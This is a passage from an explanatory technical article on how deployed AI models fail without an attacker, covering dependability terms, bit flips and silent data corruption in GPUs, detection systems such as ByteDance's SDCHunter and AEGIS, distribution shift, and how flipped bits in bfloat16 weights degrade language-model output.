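# Random faults, out-of-range inputs and distribution shift in deployed AI models

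## Faults, input ranges and distribution shift: the basic ideas

A deployed AI model is a trained model that handles live requests, such as scoring a loan application, recognising pedestrians for a car or answering a customer's question. It can go wrong without any attacker. Radiation and wear flip bits in the chips that run it, and programmers make mistakes in the software around it. A sensor or database may deliver a number outside the range the designers planned for, and conditions change over time so that they no longer match the training data. The vocabulary for hardware and software faults comes from dependability engineering, a field older than modern machine learning, while the vocabulary for changing data comes from statistics. The two do not fit together perfectly, because a model can give wrong answers while every part of it works as designed.

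### The path of a request

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for the total cost of an order of two subs at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% fee and a $5 tip. Preprocessing software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. For a camera, the same stage would rescale an image, and for a credit model it would collect columns from database tables.

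Then the model computes. Its weights are numbers that training fixed and that sit in memory from one request to the next. Its activations are numbers it calculates afresh from each input, layer by layer, mostly by multiplying earlier activations by weights and adding up the products. The last layer yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … zₙ into probabilities:

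pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The serving software, the program that receives requests and runs the model, picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. An application then acts on the answer, perhaps by charging the customer's card. Softmax turns any finite logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so corrupted logits that are still finite produce a well-formed set of probabilities, with no sign of the error.

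Faults can enter at every stage. On the input side, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a fractured lens that lets moisture condense. In preprocessing, a join between two database tables can fail and leave zeros in place of a user's activity, a case that Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) examine in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A defective chip can corrupt weights and activations, and so can a bug in the code that multiplies them. The content filter that checks the model's answer can also fail. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that in 3.8% of the severe incidents they classified at Microsoft, the symptom was a filter that blocked valid text or let harmful text through.

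### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

An experiment in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a fault, an error and a failure. The team used fault injection, deliberately flipping bits in a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran language models. In one run, a register, a small store inside the processor, held a value of about 0.2. Flipping one bit changed this to roughly 6.8 × 10³⁷, because the bit belonged to the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. The flip was the fault. The wrong value was the error,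 which the next calculations spread to a second register. The failure occurred when the model's output differed from that of a run without the flip. Hardware engineers call a temporary flip that leaves the chip undamaged a soft error, although it is a fault in the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues.

The chain from fault to error to failure can stop early. A defective circuit that no calculation uses is a dormant fault. An error that no mechanism has detected is a latent error, and it may disappear harmlessly if the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. The chain can also continue upwards, since the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. If a GPU returns the wrong result for a multiplication, the GPU has failed, and its wrong result is a fault in the model that uses it. If the model then gives a wrong total, that is a fault in the delivery service.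 Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on the system being described, which has to be specified.

### Random and systematic, temporary and permanent

Safety engineers divide failures by how they arise. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, defines two classes, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. The Bielefeld group RVS concludes that all software failures are systematic under this standard.

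The remedy depends on the kind of fault. A second identical chip gives protection if chips fail independently, but a second copy of a buggy program gives the same wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues therefore call for separate designs when the fault is a reproducible design flaw.

It is less obvious where a trained model belongs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that techniques built on random hardware failures cannot measure how dependable a machine-learning model is, and that they distract from design flaws. That is right about the weights, which do not wear out. But the error rates people quote for models are still meaningful. If an image classifier runs deterministically and errs on 2% of photographs, it will err on the same photographs every time. The randomness comes from which photographs it receives, so the 2% rate holds only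 while the mix of photographs stays the same.

Faults also differ in how long they last. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) distinguishes transient faults, which come from radiation and other outside influences, from faults inside the chip caused by ageing or manufacturing defects. These internal faults may be permanent or intermittent. An intermittent fault can come and go with temperature, workload or power supply, so a chip may pass a test at rest but miscalculate under load. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most software bugs that survive in large programs depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and in operation they look much like transient hardware faults.

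Intent separates an accident from an attack. A cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory is an accident. Avižienis and colleagues give an example of an attack in which someone heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors and get round the software's security. It is an attack even if the same bit flips. Rates measured with randomly placed faults describe only accidents, because an attacker can look for the most damaging bit, whereas radiation has no target.

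### Masked, detected and silent outcomes

Chai and colleagues divide hardware faults in a running model into three kinds, according to their outcome. A masked fault does not change the output. A detected fault crashes the program or sets off an alarm. With a silent fault, the program finishes but returns a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC).

In the experiments of Chai and colleagues, which covered six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, a single flipped bit caused a crash or a silent corruption in 21.7% of runs on average and was masked in the rest. With eight flips per run, the figure rose to 85.6%. Most of the increase came from crashes, perhaps because a program that has crashed can no longer finish with a wrong answer. These rates assume that bits have already flipped and don't measure how often that happens in service. The team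 also counted any changed token as a corruption, whether the result was a harmless rewording or a wrong dosage.

The effect of a corrupted number depends on what the program uses it for. A corrupted memory address often points to memory the program isn't allowed to access, so the program stops. A corrupted value in the middle of a calculation is still a number, so the program can keep running without reporting an error. Floating-point instructions, which do most of a model's arithmetic on fractions, accounted for 59% of the silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues found.

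*PHOENIX* (2026) observes that a masked fault and a silent corruption look the same to a user, because the program keeps running normally in both cases. The word "silent" has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues used "silent failure" for a system that stops sending anything, and "unsignaled failure" for a wrong result without a warning. Current writing on AI systems mostly uses "silent" for what they called unsignaled failure, where no crash, alarm or log entry marks the wrong output. The "silent errors" that Gu and colleagues describe are silent failures in this sense, because the degraded output reaches the user.

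### When the data change

A system can also fail when none of its parts malfunctions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of failure. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers electronics that work as designed but not well enough for the conditions, for instance when particles in the air scatter a sensor's signal. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault in the second case is in the specification, which omitted something from its description of the environment.

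For a trained model, the most important part of that description is usually an unwritten assumption that new cases will come from the same probability distribution as past ones. Training finds weights that do well on a sample of past cases, and the result carries over to new cases if this assumption holds. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls it the default assumption when a model is built in the ordinary way, and gives the example of a cat detector that a company trains once, installs in a cat door and never updates.

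Write x for the input and y for the correct output, or label. The distribution of cases is then P(x,y), the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) describes which inputs occur, and P(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x,y) between training and use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines the three main kinds by the factor that changes.

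In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model still performs worse because it only approximates P(y|x) and had few or no night images to learn from.

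In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common and its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 5% of patients have influenza, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 30%. In an epidemic, with 30% of patients infected, the chance rises to about 77%, but a model trained when 5% were infected will still output about 30%.

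In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain after the correct answer has changed to Inter Miami. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what the model is trained to learn.

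The types of shift are less distinct than their definitions suggest. In the influenza example, P(y|x) also changed, from 30% to 77%, but this is called label shift because the probability of the symptom given the disease did not change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests, as a rule of thumb, assuming covariate shift where the input causes the label and label shift where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. The chapter also describes a case that no method can solve. If the names "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, every old label would be wrong, but the pictures would be the same as before, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

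### In range, and still shifted

An out-of-range value is a number outside the interval that training covered or that the design allows. It can be identified from that value alone. An age of 400 is out of range, and so was the size of the feature file that took down much of the internet company Cloudflare's network in November 2025. Numbers inside the model can also be out of range. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, a simple limit on the register would have caught a value of 6.8 × 10³⁷ where 0.2 was expected.

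Distribution shift is a property of many cases together, and every single one of them can pass the range check. In the influenza example the input has only two possible values, cough and no cough, and both are legitimate. What changed is the share of patients who cough, from 13.5% to 31%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general form of one such change under the name of sub-population shift. The data are a mixture of K groups, and only the proportions differ:

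Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x,y) → Σᵢ βᵢ pᵢ(x,y)

The distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. If the model performed poorly on a group that made up 2% of the training data and now makes up 40% of the traffic, the model's average accuracy falls, even though none of the inputs are of a new kind.

A shift in the recorded numbers can come from a data fault rather than a change in the world. Leest and colleagues describe a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel, or a failed join may have filled in zeros for users who listen as much as ever. A range check passes the data in both cases, because zero is a valid value for subscribers who really are inactive. The first case may call for retraining and the second for repairing the data pipeline, but an engineer cannot tell which has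 occurred from the activity column alone.

### Why silent failures take longer to find

A crash often leaves evidence, such as an error message or a core dump (a copy of the program's memory when it stopped), and a timeout can catch a hang. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts crashes and hangs with silent bugs, which give no such signal and tend to persist in whatever software builds on the faulty code.

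The correct total for the delivery order is $29, but Google's Gemma 3 model answered $100 when Gu and colleagues ran it on a faulty version of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The steps in its answer looked as orderly as those in a correct one. The bug cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by nearly 30% and raised no error or warning. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause, a mistake in how the software handled sliding-window attention, which limits how much of the preceding text a layer uses. It is hard to identify the cause from a drop in accuracy alone. The resolved silent bugs that Gu and colleagues studied in vLLM and a similar program came from the serving engine, the model definition, the low-level GPU code and rounding, and each of these accounted for less than a third of the bugs.

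Ordinary monitoring often misses wrong answers. One Microsoft alarm reproduced by Chen and colleagues goes off when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but a call that returns nonsense on time counts as a success. People, including customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, and incidents in the AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. These figures also cover crashes and slow responses, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so wrong answers that trigger no alarm explain only part of the differences. Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who discover invalid output, which may stem from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse.

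The wait can be even longer with distribution shift, because the correct answers arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback. A lender finds out months after approving a loan that the borrower has defaulted, and the same model scores every new applicant in the meantime.

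## Chips that return wrong results without reporting an error

Most of what engineers know about silent data corruption comes from data centres that train large models, where one faulty GPU among thousands can ruin weeks of training.

### How a chip comes to miscalculate

A chip represents 0 and 1 by low and high voltages, and several physical processes can turn one into the other. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. A neutron from a cosmic ray, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, can release enough charge to cause a soft error. Noise in the power supply changes how fast signals travel, so a signal may arrive too late for the circuit that needs it. The location of manufacturing defects varies from chip to chip, and some chips pass every factory test but start to fail weeks or months later. Transistors also wear out over a longer period,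 so designers leave margins of voltage and speed.

A permanent defect can cause errors only some of the time. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor in which one control signal was stuck, so that instructions always treated their first input as ready. When they ran the same multiplication twice in a row, the first started before its input had arrived and used a zero, while the second used the right value and gave the right answer. Real chips behave similarly. Of the 100 defective servers the team analysed, only one could be made to fail by repeating a single instruction.

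Data-centre memory uses error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that the memory computes when it stores a value and checks when it reads the value back. ECC protects a number only while it is in storage. If a multiplier returns 54 when the right answer is 50, the memory computes the extra bits from 54 and every later check passes. Engineers could catch such errors by building each arithmetic circuit twice and comparing the results, but Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that this adds more than 100% to the area and energy of the duplicated parts.

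Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the logic of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU whose caches and memory had error-correcting codes (ECC). The faults still caused about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 hangs and detected errors. Software often checks for infinities and NaN ("not a number", which marks an undefined result such as 0/0), but these made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values. About half the corrupted values were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

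### How common defective chips are

Meta and Google drew attention to the problem in 2021. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes a processor in which one core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. The error made a compressed file appear to have a size of zero, so the software skipped it, and files went missing from a database. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls such cores "mercurial" and reports a few of them per several thousand machines.

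Later figures are similar. Mitra and colleagues estimate from Google's fleet that 5,000 chips per million have a defect that factory testing missed or that appears early in service, while the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt results. Meta also reports silent corruption in about one device in a thousand, and puts the rate of bit flips from radiation at one in a million.

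A defective chip can run for a long time between errors. Google's known defective machine-learning accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked running, or about one every 45 days. Such errors occur regularly in large training jobs because these use so many chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days while training a model on 16,000 GPUs.

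### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed offline stress tests that used real workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training.

Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to accumulated wear, and the vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues, who also see chips fail well before the end of their expected life, attribute the failures to manufacturing defects that get worse with use. The dates can't show which explanation is right, because they record only when a corruption was first noticed. A circuit that was weak from the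 start might run for a year before it processes an input that exposes the fault. Under either explanation, a single test at delivery is not enough to catch these faults.

Whether a faulty GPU gives a wrong result depends on the operation, the number format and the input values. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication. One failed only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit, and all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats tested. In a separate test, one GPU failed only when the inputs were in certain ranges. When the GPUs repeated the work that had exposed their faults, some gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts showed no sign of the faults.

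Ready-made stress tests miss most of these devices. Hardware diagnostic tools found 30% of them, and GPU-Burn, which runs matrix multiplications in a loop, found 20%. The best offline test, PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, found 37.5%.

One of ByteDance's cases shows how a hardware fault can look like a software bug. The program was about to look up tokens in an embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each token. It first divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and took the remainder. With a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, the remainder must lie between 0 and 99,999. The faulty GPU returned a number outside the valid range, and the program kept running until, a few lines later, it tried to read a row that did not exist and crashed. The error message pointed to the lookup code, which was correct, and the developers suspected a bug. If the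 wrong remainder had fallen within the valid range, the program would have fetched the weights of a different token and kept running.

### Finding the device by replaying the work

A defective GPU may fail only on the exact work that exposed it, so ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, repeats that work. This relies on healthy GPUs producing identical bits from identical inputs, which they do not do by default. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the choice of GPU code and the order in which GPUs combine their results, both in normal training and in replays. This changes speed by less than 0.01%.

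In a large training job, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. Within a group, the layers are divided into stages, and each stage passes its activations to the next. SDCHunter uses this arrangement as follows:

1. When the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) jumps, or the program fails in an odd way, SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training.
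2. It divides the groups into two replicas and gives both replicas the same data.
3. Wherever one stage hands over to the next, it computes a hash, a short number derived from all the values being passed on. It then compares the hashes from the two replicas. If they differ and it is unclear which replica is wrong, a third one on spare healthy machines decides.
4. It removes the suspect group, and training resumes on the remaining machines within an hour.
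5. Offline, it repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU. Engineers then replay the same work many times to confirm the defect.

The search has two phases because detailed checking is slow. Hashing after every operation added 684% to the running time in ByteDance's measurements, while SDCHunter's overhead stayed below 4%.

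SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs in production. Zheng and colleagues report that it covers all the confirmed cases, but that count leaves out any defective GPUs that nobody suspected. In their more informative fault-injection test, SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults, on average three training steps after they occurred. The tool's main weakness is that it starts only after something looks wrong.

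### Checking while the job runs

Many corrupted calculations cause no visible failure. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS found 18 incidents of corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days.

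AEGIS checks matrix multiplication with a checksum. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The check compares the row sums of the product C = AB with the result of multiplying A by the row sums of B. The second calculation takes much less computation than the full product because it multiplies A by a single column. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty circuit returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, and the check would fail.

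Rounding can hide a real fault, because the two ways of computing the checksum give slightly different results even on a healthy chip. Models often store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, which makes these differences larger. GPUs usually add up the products in 32 bits before rounding the result to 16, so AEGIS takes its checksum from the 32-bit values. In a fault-injection test, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums taken after rounding to detect them at a similar rate.

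AEGIS also checks calculations that training does twice. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and recomputes them for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The two calculations should give identical bits, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This comparison detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings detected the other six.

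When a checksum fails, AEGIS saves the rows involved and recomputes them while the GPU is idle, waiting for data from another stage. It reports a corruption only if the recomputed bits differ. In production, AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to a sample of operations.

Lei and colleagues also tried AEGIS on eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight, and the vendor's diagnostics detected two. The comparison is biased against the vendor's diagnostics, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before they went into service. One of the faults was a flipped bit in memory that ECC should have flagged but did not. During deployment, AEGIS is known to have missed one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

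All the incidents came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPU, although they could disappear for a while. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot and corrupted results again a month later.

### Testing a whole fleet

Meta's three methods cover all its servers, whatever they run. Fleetscanner tests a machine when it is out of service for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet in days. When Meta compared the two on its processors in 2022, Ripple found 70% of the faults in 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months to find the same ones. Only Fleetscanner found a further 23%, and only Ripple found the remaining 7%. At the time, Fleetscanner tested each machine about every 180 days, but by 2025 Meta had shortened the interval to between 45 and 60 days.

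Hardware Sentinel analyses the exceptions that applications raise, looking for anomalies tied to a particular core, and doesn't need to run tests. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones, because by the time a GPU's logs looked abnormal it was too late. The method depends on a defective chip sometimes causing exceptions as well as returning wrong numbers, and many of the GPUs caused none.

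Google's experience also suggests that no single method is enough. On one of its server platforms, testing before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and later testing found 29%. Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important software services found the last 10%.

### What carries over to models in use

A defective GPU is still defective after it moves from training to serving, and serving a model also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Failure rates in serving may differ from those in training, though. If Zheng and colleagues are right about wear, a chip under a lighter load may last longer.

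Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, ran a small language model on GPUs that had corrupted training jobs. All 220 requests on one class of faulty GPU and all 240 on another triggered the serving software's NaN alarm. This is compatible with the 1.01% that Tung and colleagues found, because they counted corrupted values rather than requests. A single request involves billions of operations, and one NaN can spread through everything computed from it.

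Finite errors are harder to notice. Yi and colleagues gave wrong but finite search scores from faulty GPUs to a research assistant running on healthy hardware. They chose 27 cases in which the errors had changed the top ten search results. In seven of these, counted across two models, the assistant cited different evidence in all eight repeats but reached the same verdict. In cases chosen without that condition, the faulty scores made no more difference than rerunning the assistant with the healthy scores.

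A jump in the loss can reveal these faults during training, but a deployed model has no loss curve to monitor, and users seldom know what the right answer would have been. When training goes wrong, engineers can also return to a checkpoint, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found that repeating the latest step can undo much of the harm. In deployment, someone may act on a wrong answer before anyone notices the fault.

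Replay is also difficult because healthy serving systems do not always return the same output for the same request. They process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of additions, which changes the rounding. tianpan.co's *silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) cites a test in which a team sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, with random token selection switched off, and received 80 different answers from healthy hardware. An exact comparison would have raised repeated false alarms. Operators could fix the batch size and the order of operations for a replay, as ByteDance does in training, but they would also need to have kept the original request and its settings.

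Serving has no backward pass either, so it does not normally repeat the calculations that gave AEGIS most of its detections. Checksums still work, but with more overhead. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) measured a slowdown of about 6–13% in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) explains that serving already spends much of its time waiting for memory, and checksums add more memory traffic.

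Altenbernd and colleagues tested a cheaper check. Each number in a matrix product comes from one row x and one column y, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|x·y| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖y‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Apart from rounding, a result above the limit must be wrong. The check slowed the model by less than 5% and, in ordinary layers, caught 99% as many injected faults as the checksums did. That figure fell to 55% on the router of a mixture-of-experts model. The router chooses which sections of the network process each token, and even a small error can change its choice. Both methods also missed some errors that changed the model's answer, especially small ones.

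Mitra and colleagues suggest that operators reduce the overhead further by checking only a sample of a chip's work. A defective chip makes errors repeatedly, so operators can still expect to catch it eventually, but some of its wrong answers will reach users before then.

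## What a flipped bit does to a model, and how to limit the damage

Most flipped bits do a model little harm. Rounding already makes its weights approximate, and each output is a sum of thousands of products, so a small error in one product rarely changes the answer. Most of the damage comes from flips that make a number enormous, and only a few of the bits in a number can do that.

### The arithmetic of a flipped bit

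Many language models store their weights and activations in bfloat16. One of the 16 bits, s, gives the sign. Eight exponent bits form a whole number e between 0 and 255, which sets the scale, and seven mantissa bits, m, give the digits after the binary point. Apart from a few special patterns, the value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The number 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use it to show what happens when the top exponent bit flips. The exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and 0.5 turns into 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. No other single flip in the same number makes it larger than 1:

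| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |

In general, flipping one mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0 at the lowest bit, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), which is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and 2^128 for the highest.

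A flip from 0 to 1 in the exponent enlarges the number, and a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it. Numbers of 2 or more already have a 1 in the top exponent bit, so flipping that bit sends them almost to zero. The same flip turns numbers from 1 up to 2 into infinity or NaN, because the format reserves an exponent of eight ones for those. Most weights are well below 1, and the flip makes them huge but finite. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

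Other formats limit the damage. Float16 also has 16 bits, but only five are exponent bits and its largest value is 65,504, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped two bits in a random weight of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Of the three floating-point formats they compared, bfloat16 was the most fragile and float16 the most robust. Versions of the model with weights rounded to 4-bit or 8-bit integers kept almost all their accuracy, because such short integers cannot represent an extreme value.

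Robustness to faults is a weak reason to choose a format, though. *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes a test in which one vulnerable type of layer in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini ran in 8-bit integers while the rest stayed in float16. The change raised accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 81.76% to 83.01% when a fault occurred, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when none did. Nearly all requests run without a fault, so the change would lose more correct answers than it saved.

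### How one wrong number spreads

A language model's activations form a table with one row for each token and one column for each feature, and most layers multiply this table by a table of weights. Sun and colleagues flipped bits in both tables and traced the errors. Flipping a bit in a weight made a whole column wrong, because the layer used that weight for every token. The next layer mixed the columns, which made every activation wrong. When they flipped a bit in an activation, the error spread only along that token's row. A flipped weight also stays in memory and affects every later request until someone reloads the model.

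How far an outlier travels depends on three parts of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In attention, each token's new values are a weighted average of values from that token and the ones before it, so a corrupted row can contaminate later rows. Residual connections add a layer's output to its input:

new x = x + f(norm(x))

Here f is an attention or feed-forward layer. An outlier in x passes through the addition to the next layer, and to later layers, unless something cancels it.

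The remaining part, normalisation (norm in the formula), can limit an error but also spread it to the rest of the row. A common version divides every number in a row by the row's root mean square. If a row has 4,096 numbers of size 1 and a fault raises one of them to 10, the root mean square rises by only about 1%, and the other numbers hardly change. If the fault raises it to a million, the root mean square is about 15,600. Division then reduces the outlier to 64, which is harmless in itself, but it also shrinks the other numbers to about 0.00006, and the row loses nearly all its information about the token.

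This may explain why researchers describe normalisation so differently. Ko and colleagues list it among the parts that preserve an outlier, while Sun and colleagues show that it brings a row of extreme values back to an ordinary size. The rescaled values can still be wrong, but one damaged row among hundreds may not affect the answer. A bad weight damages every row, and Sun and colleagues found that flipped weights lowered performance more than flipped activations did. Over more than 13 million injected faults, the average loss was 2.28% of the fault-free score. The worst was 13.09%, for flipped weights in Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems.

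### Accuracy after a single flip

LLMFI, the fault-injection tool used in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, can flip a bit at a chosen moment and location. The experiments tested three models, each with about 4 to 9 billion weights, on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, maths and programming. In each run, the tool flipped one bit in a weight or an activation during one of three stages. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the prompt and caches intermediate results. In the second it generates the first token of the answer, and in the third, called decode, it generates the rest.

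Faults during the first token did the most damage. Averaged over the three models, they lowered scores by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks, with the largest drop on yes/no questions about a passage (the BoolQ test), and by up to 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers, with the largest drop on programming problems. This is partly because the first token is the answer on a multiple-choice question, so later faults changed accuracy by about 0.1 points at most. In longer answers, some later tokens also matter a lot. On one maths problem, faults at two particular steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%, while faults at most other steps had little effect. The paper suggests that such steps produce the numbers used in the calculation.

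Nearly all of the accuracy lost to random bit flips can come from a single bit position. Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% on BoolQ without faults. When the flip always hit the top exponent bit of an activation during prefill, it scored 62.79%, a drop of 21 points. A flip at a random position hits that bit one time in 16, which by itself would lower the average score by 1.3 points. The measured drop for random positions was 1.29 points.

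Chai and colleagues found the same pattern when they flipped bits in the registers of a running GPU. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register silently corrupted the output in about 24% of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The position of the bit had much less effect on crashes. LLMFI changes only the numbers in a model's tables, so it cannot reproduce most of these crashes, which come from corrupted memory addresses and similar errors. Address errors also accounted for 11% of the 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues traced, including one in which the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong place.

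Both teams found that faults near the end of the model did more damage. In LLMFI's tests, accuracy was lowest after faults in the last three or four blocks of layers. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which computes the logits, was the most vulnerable component and the normalisation layers were the least. An error in an early layer passes through many later layers, which may dampen it, whereas an error in the output layer directly affects the choice of token.

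### From faulty reasoning to garbled text

A drop in accuracy gives little idea of what users would see. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped weight bits at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and sorted the corrupted answers into four types: fluent answers with faulty logic, answers that drifted into another language, answers that stopped early, and strings of meaningless tokens.

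On competition maths problems, the types of corrupted answer changed gradually as the bit error rate rose. Faulty logic was most common at the lowest rates, language drift and early stops appeared at intermediate rates, and meaningless tokens were most common at the highest. The change was abrupt on programming tasks, where most corrupted answers had faulty logic at rates up to 10⁻⁹ and all were meaningless tokens above that.

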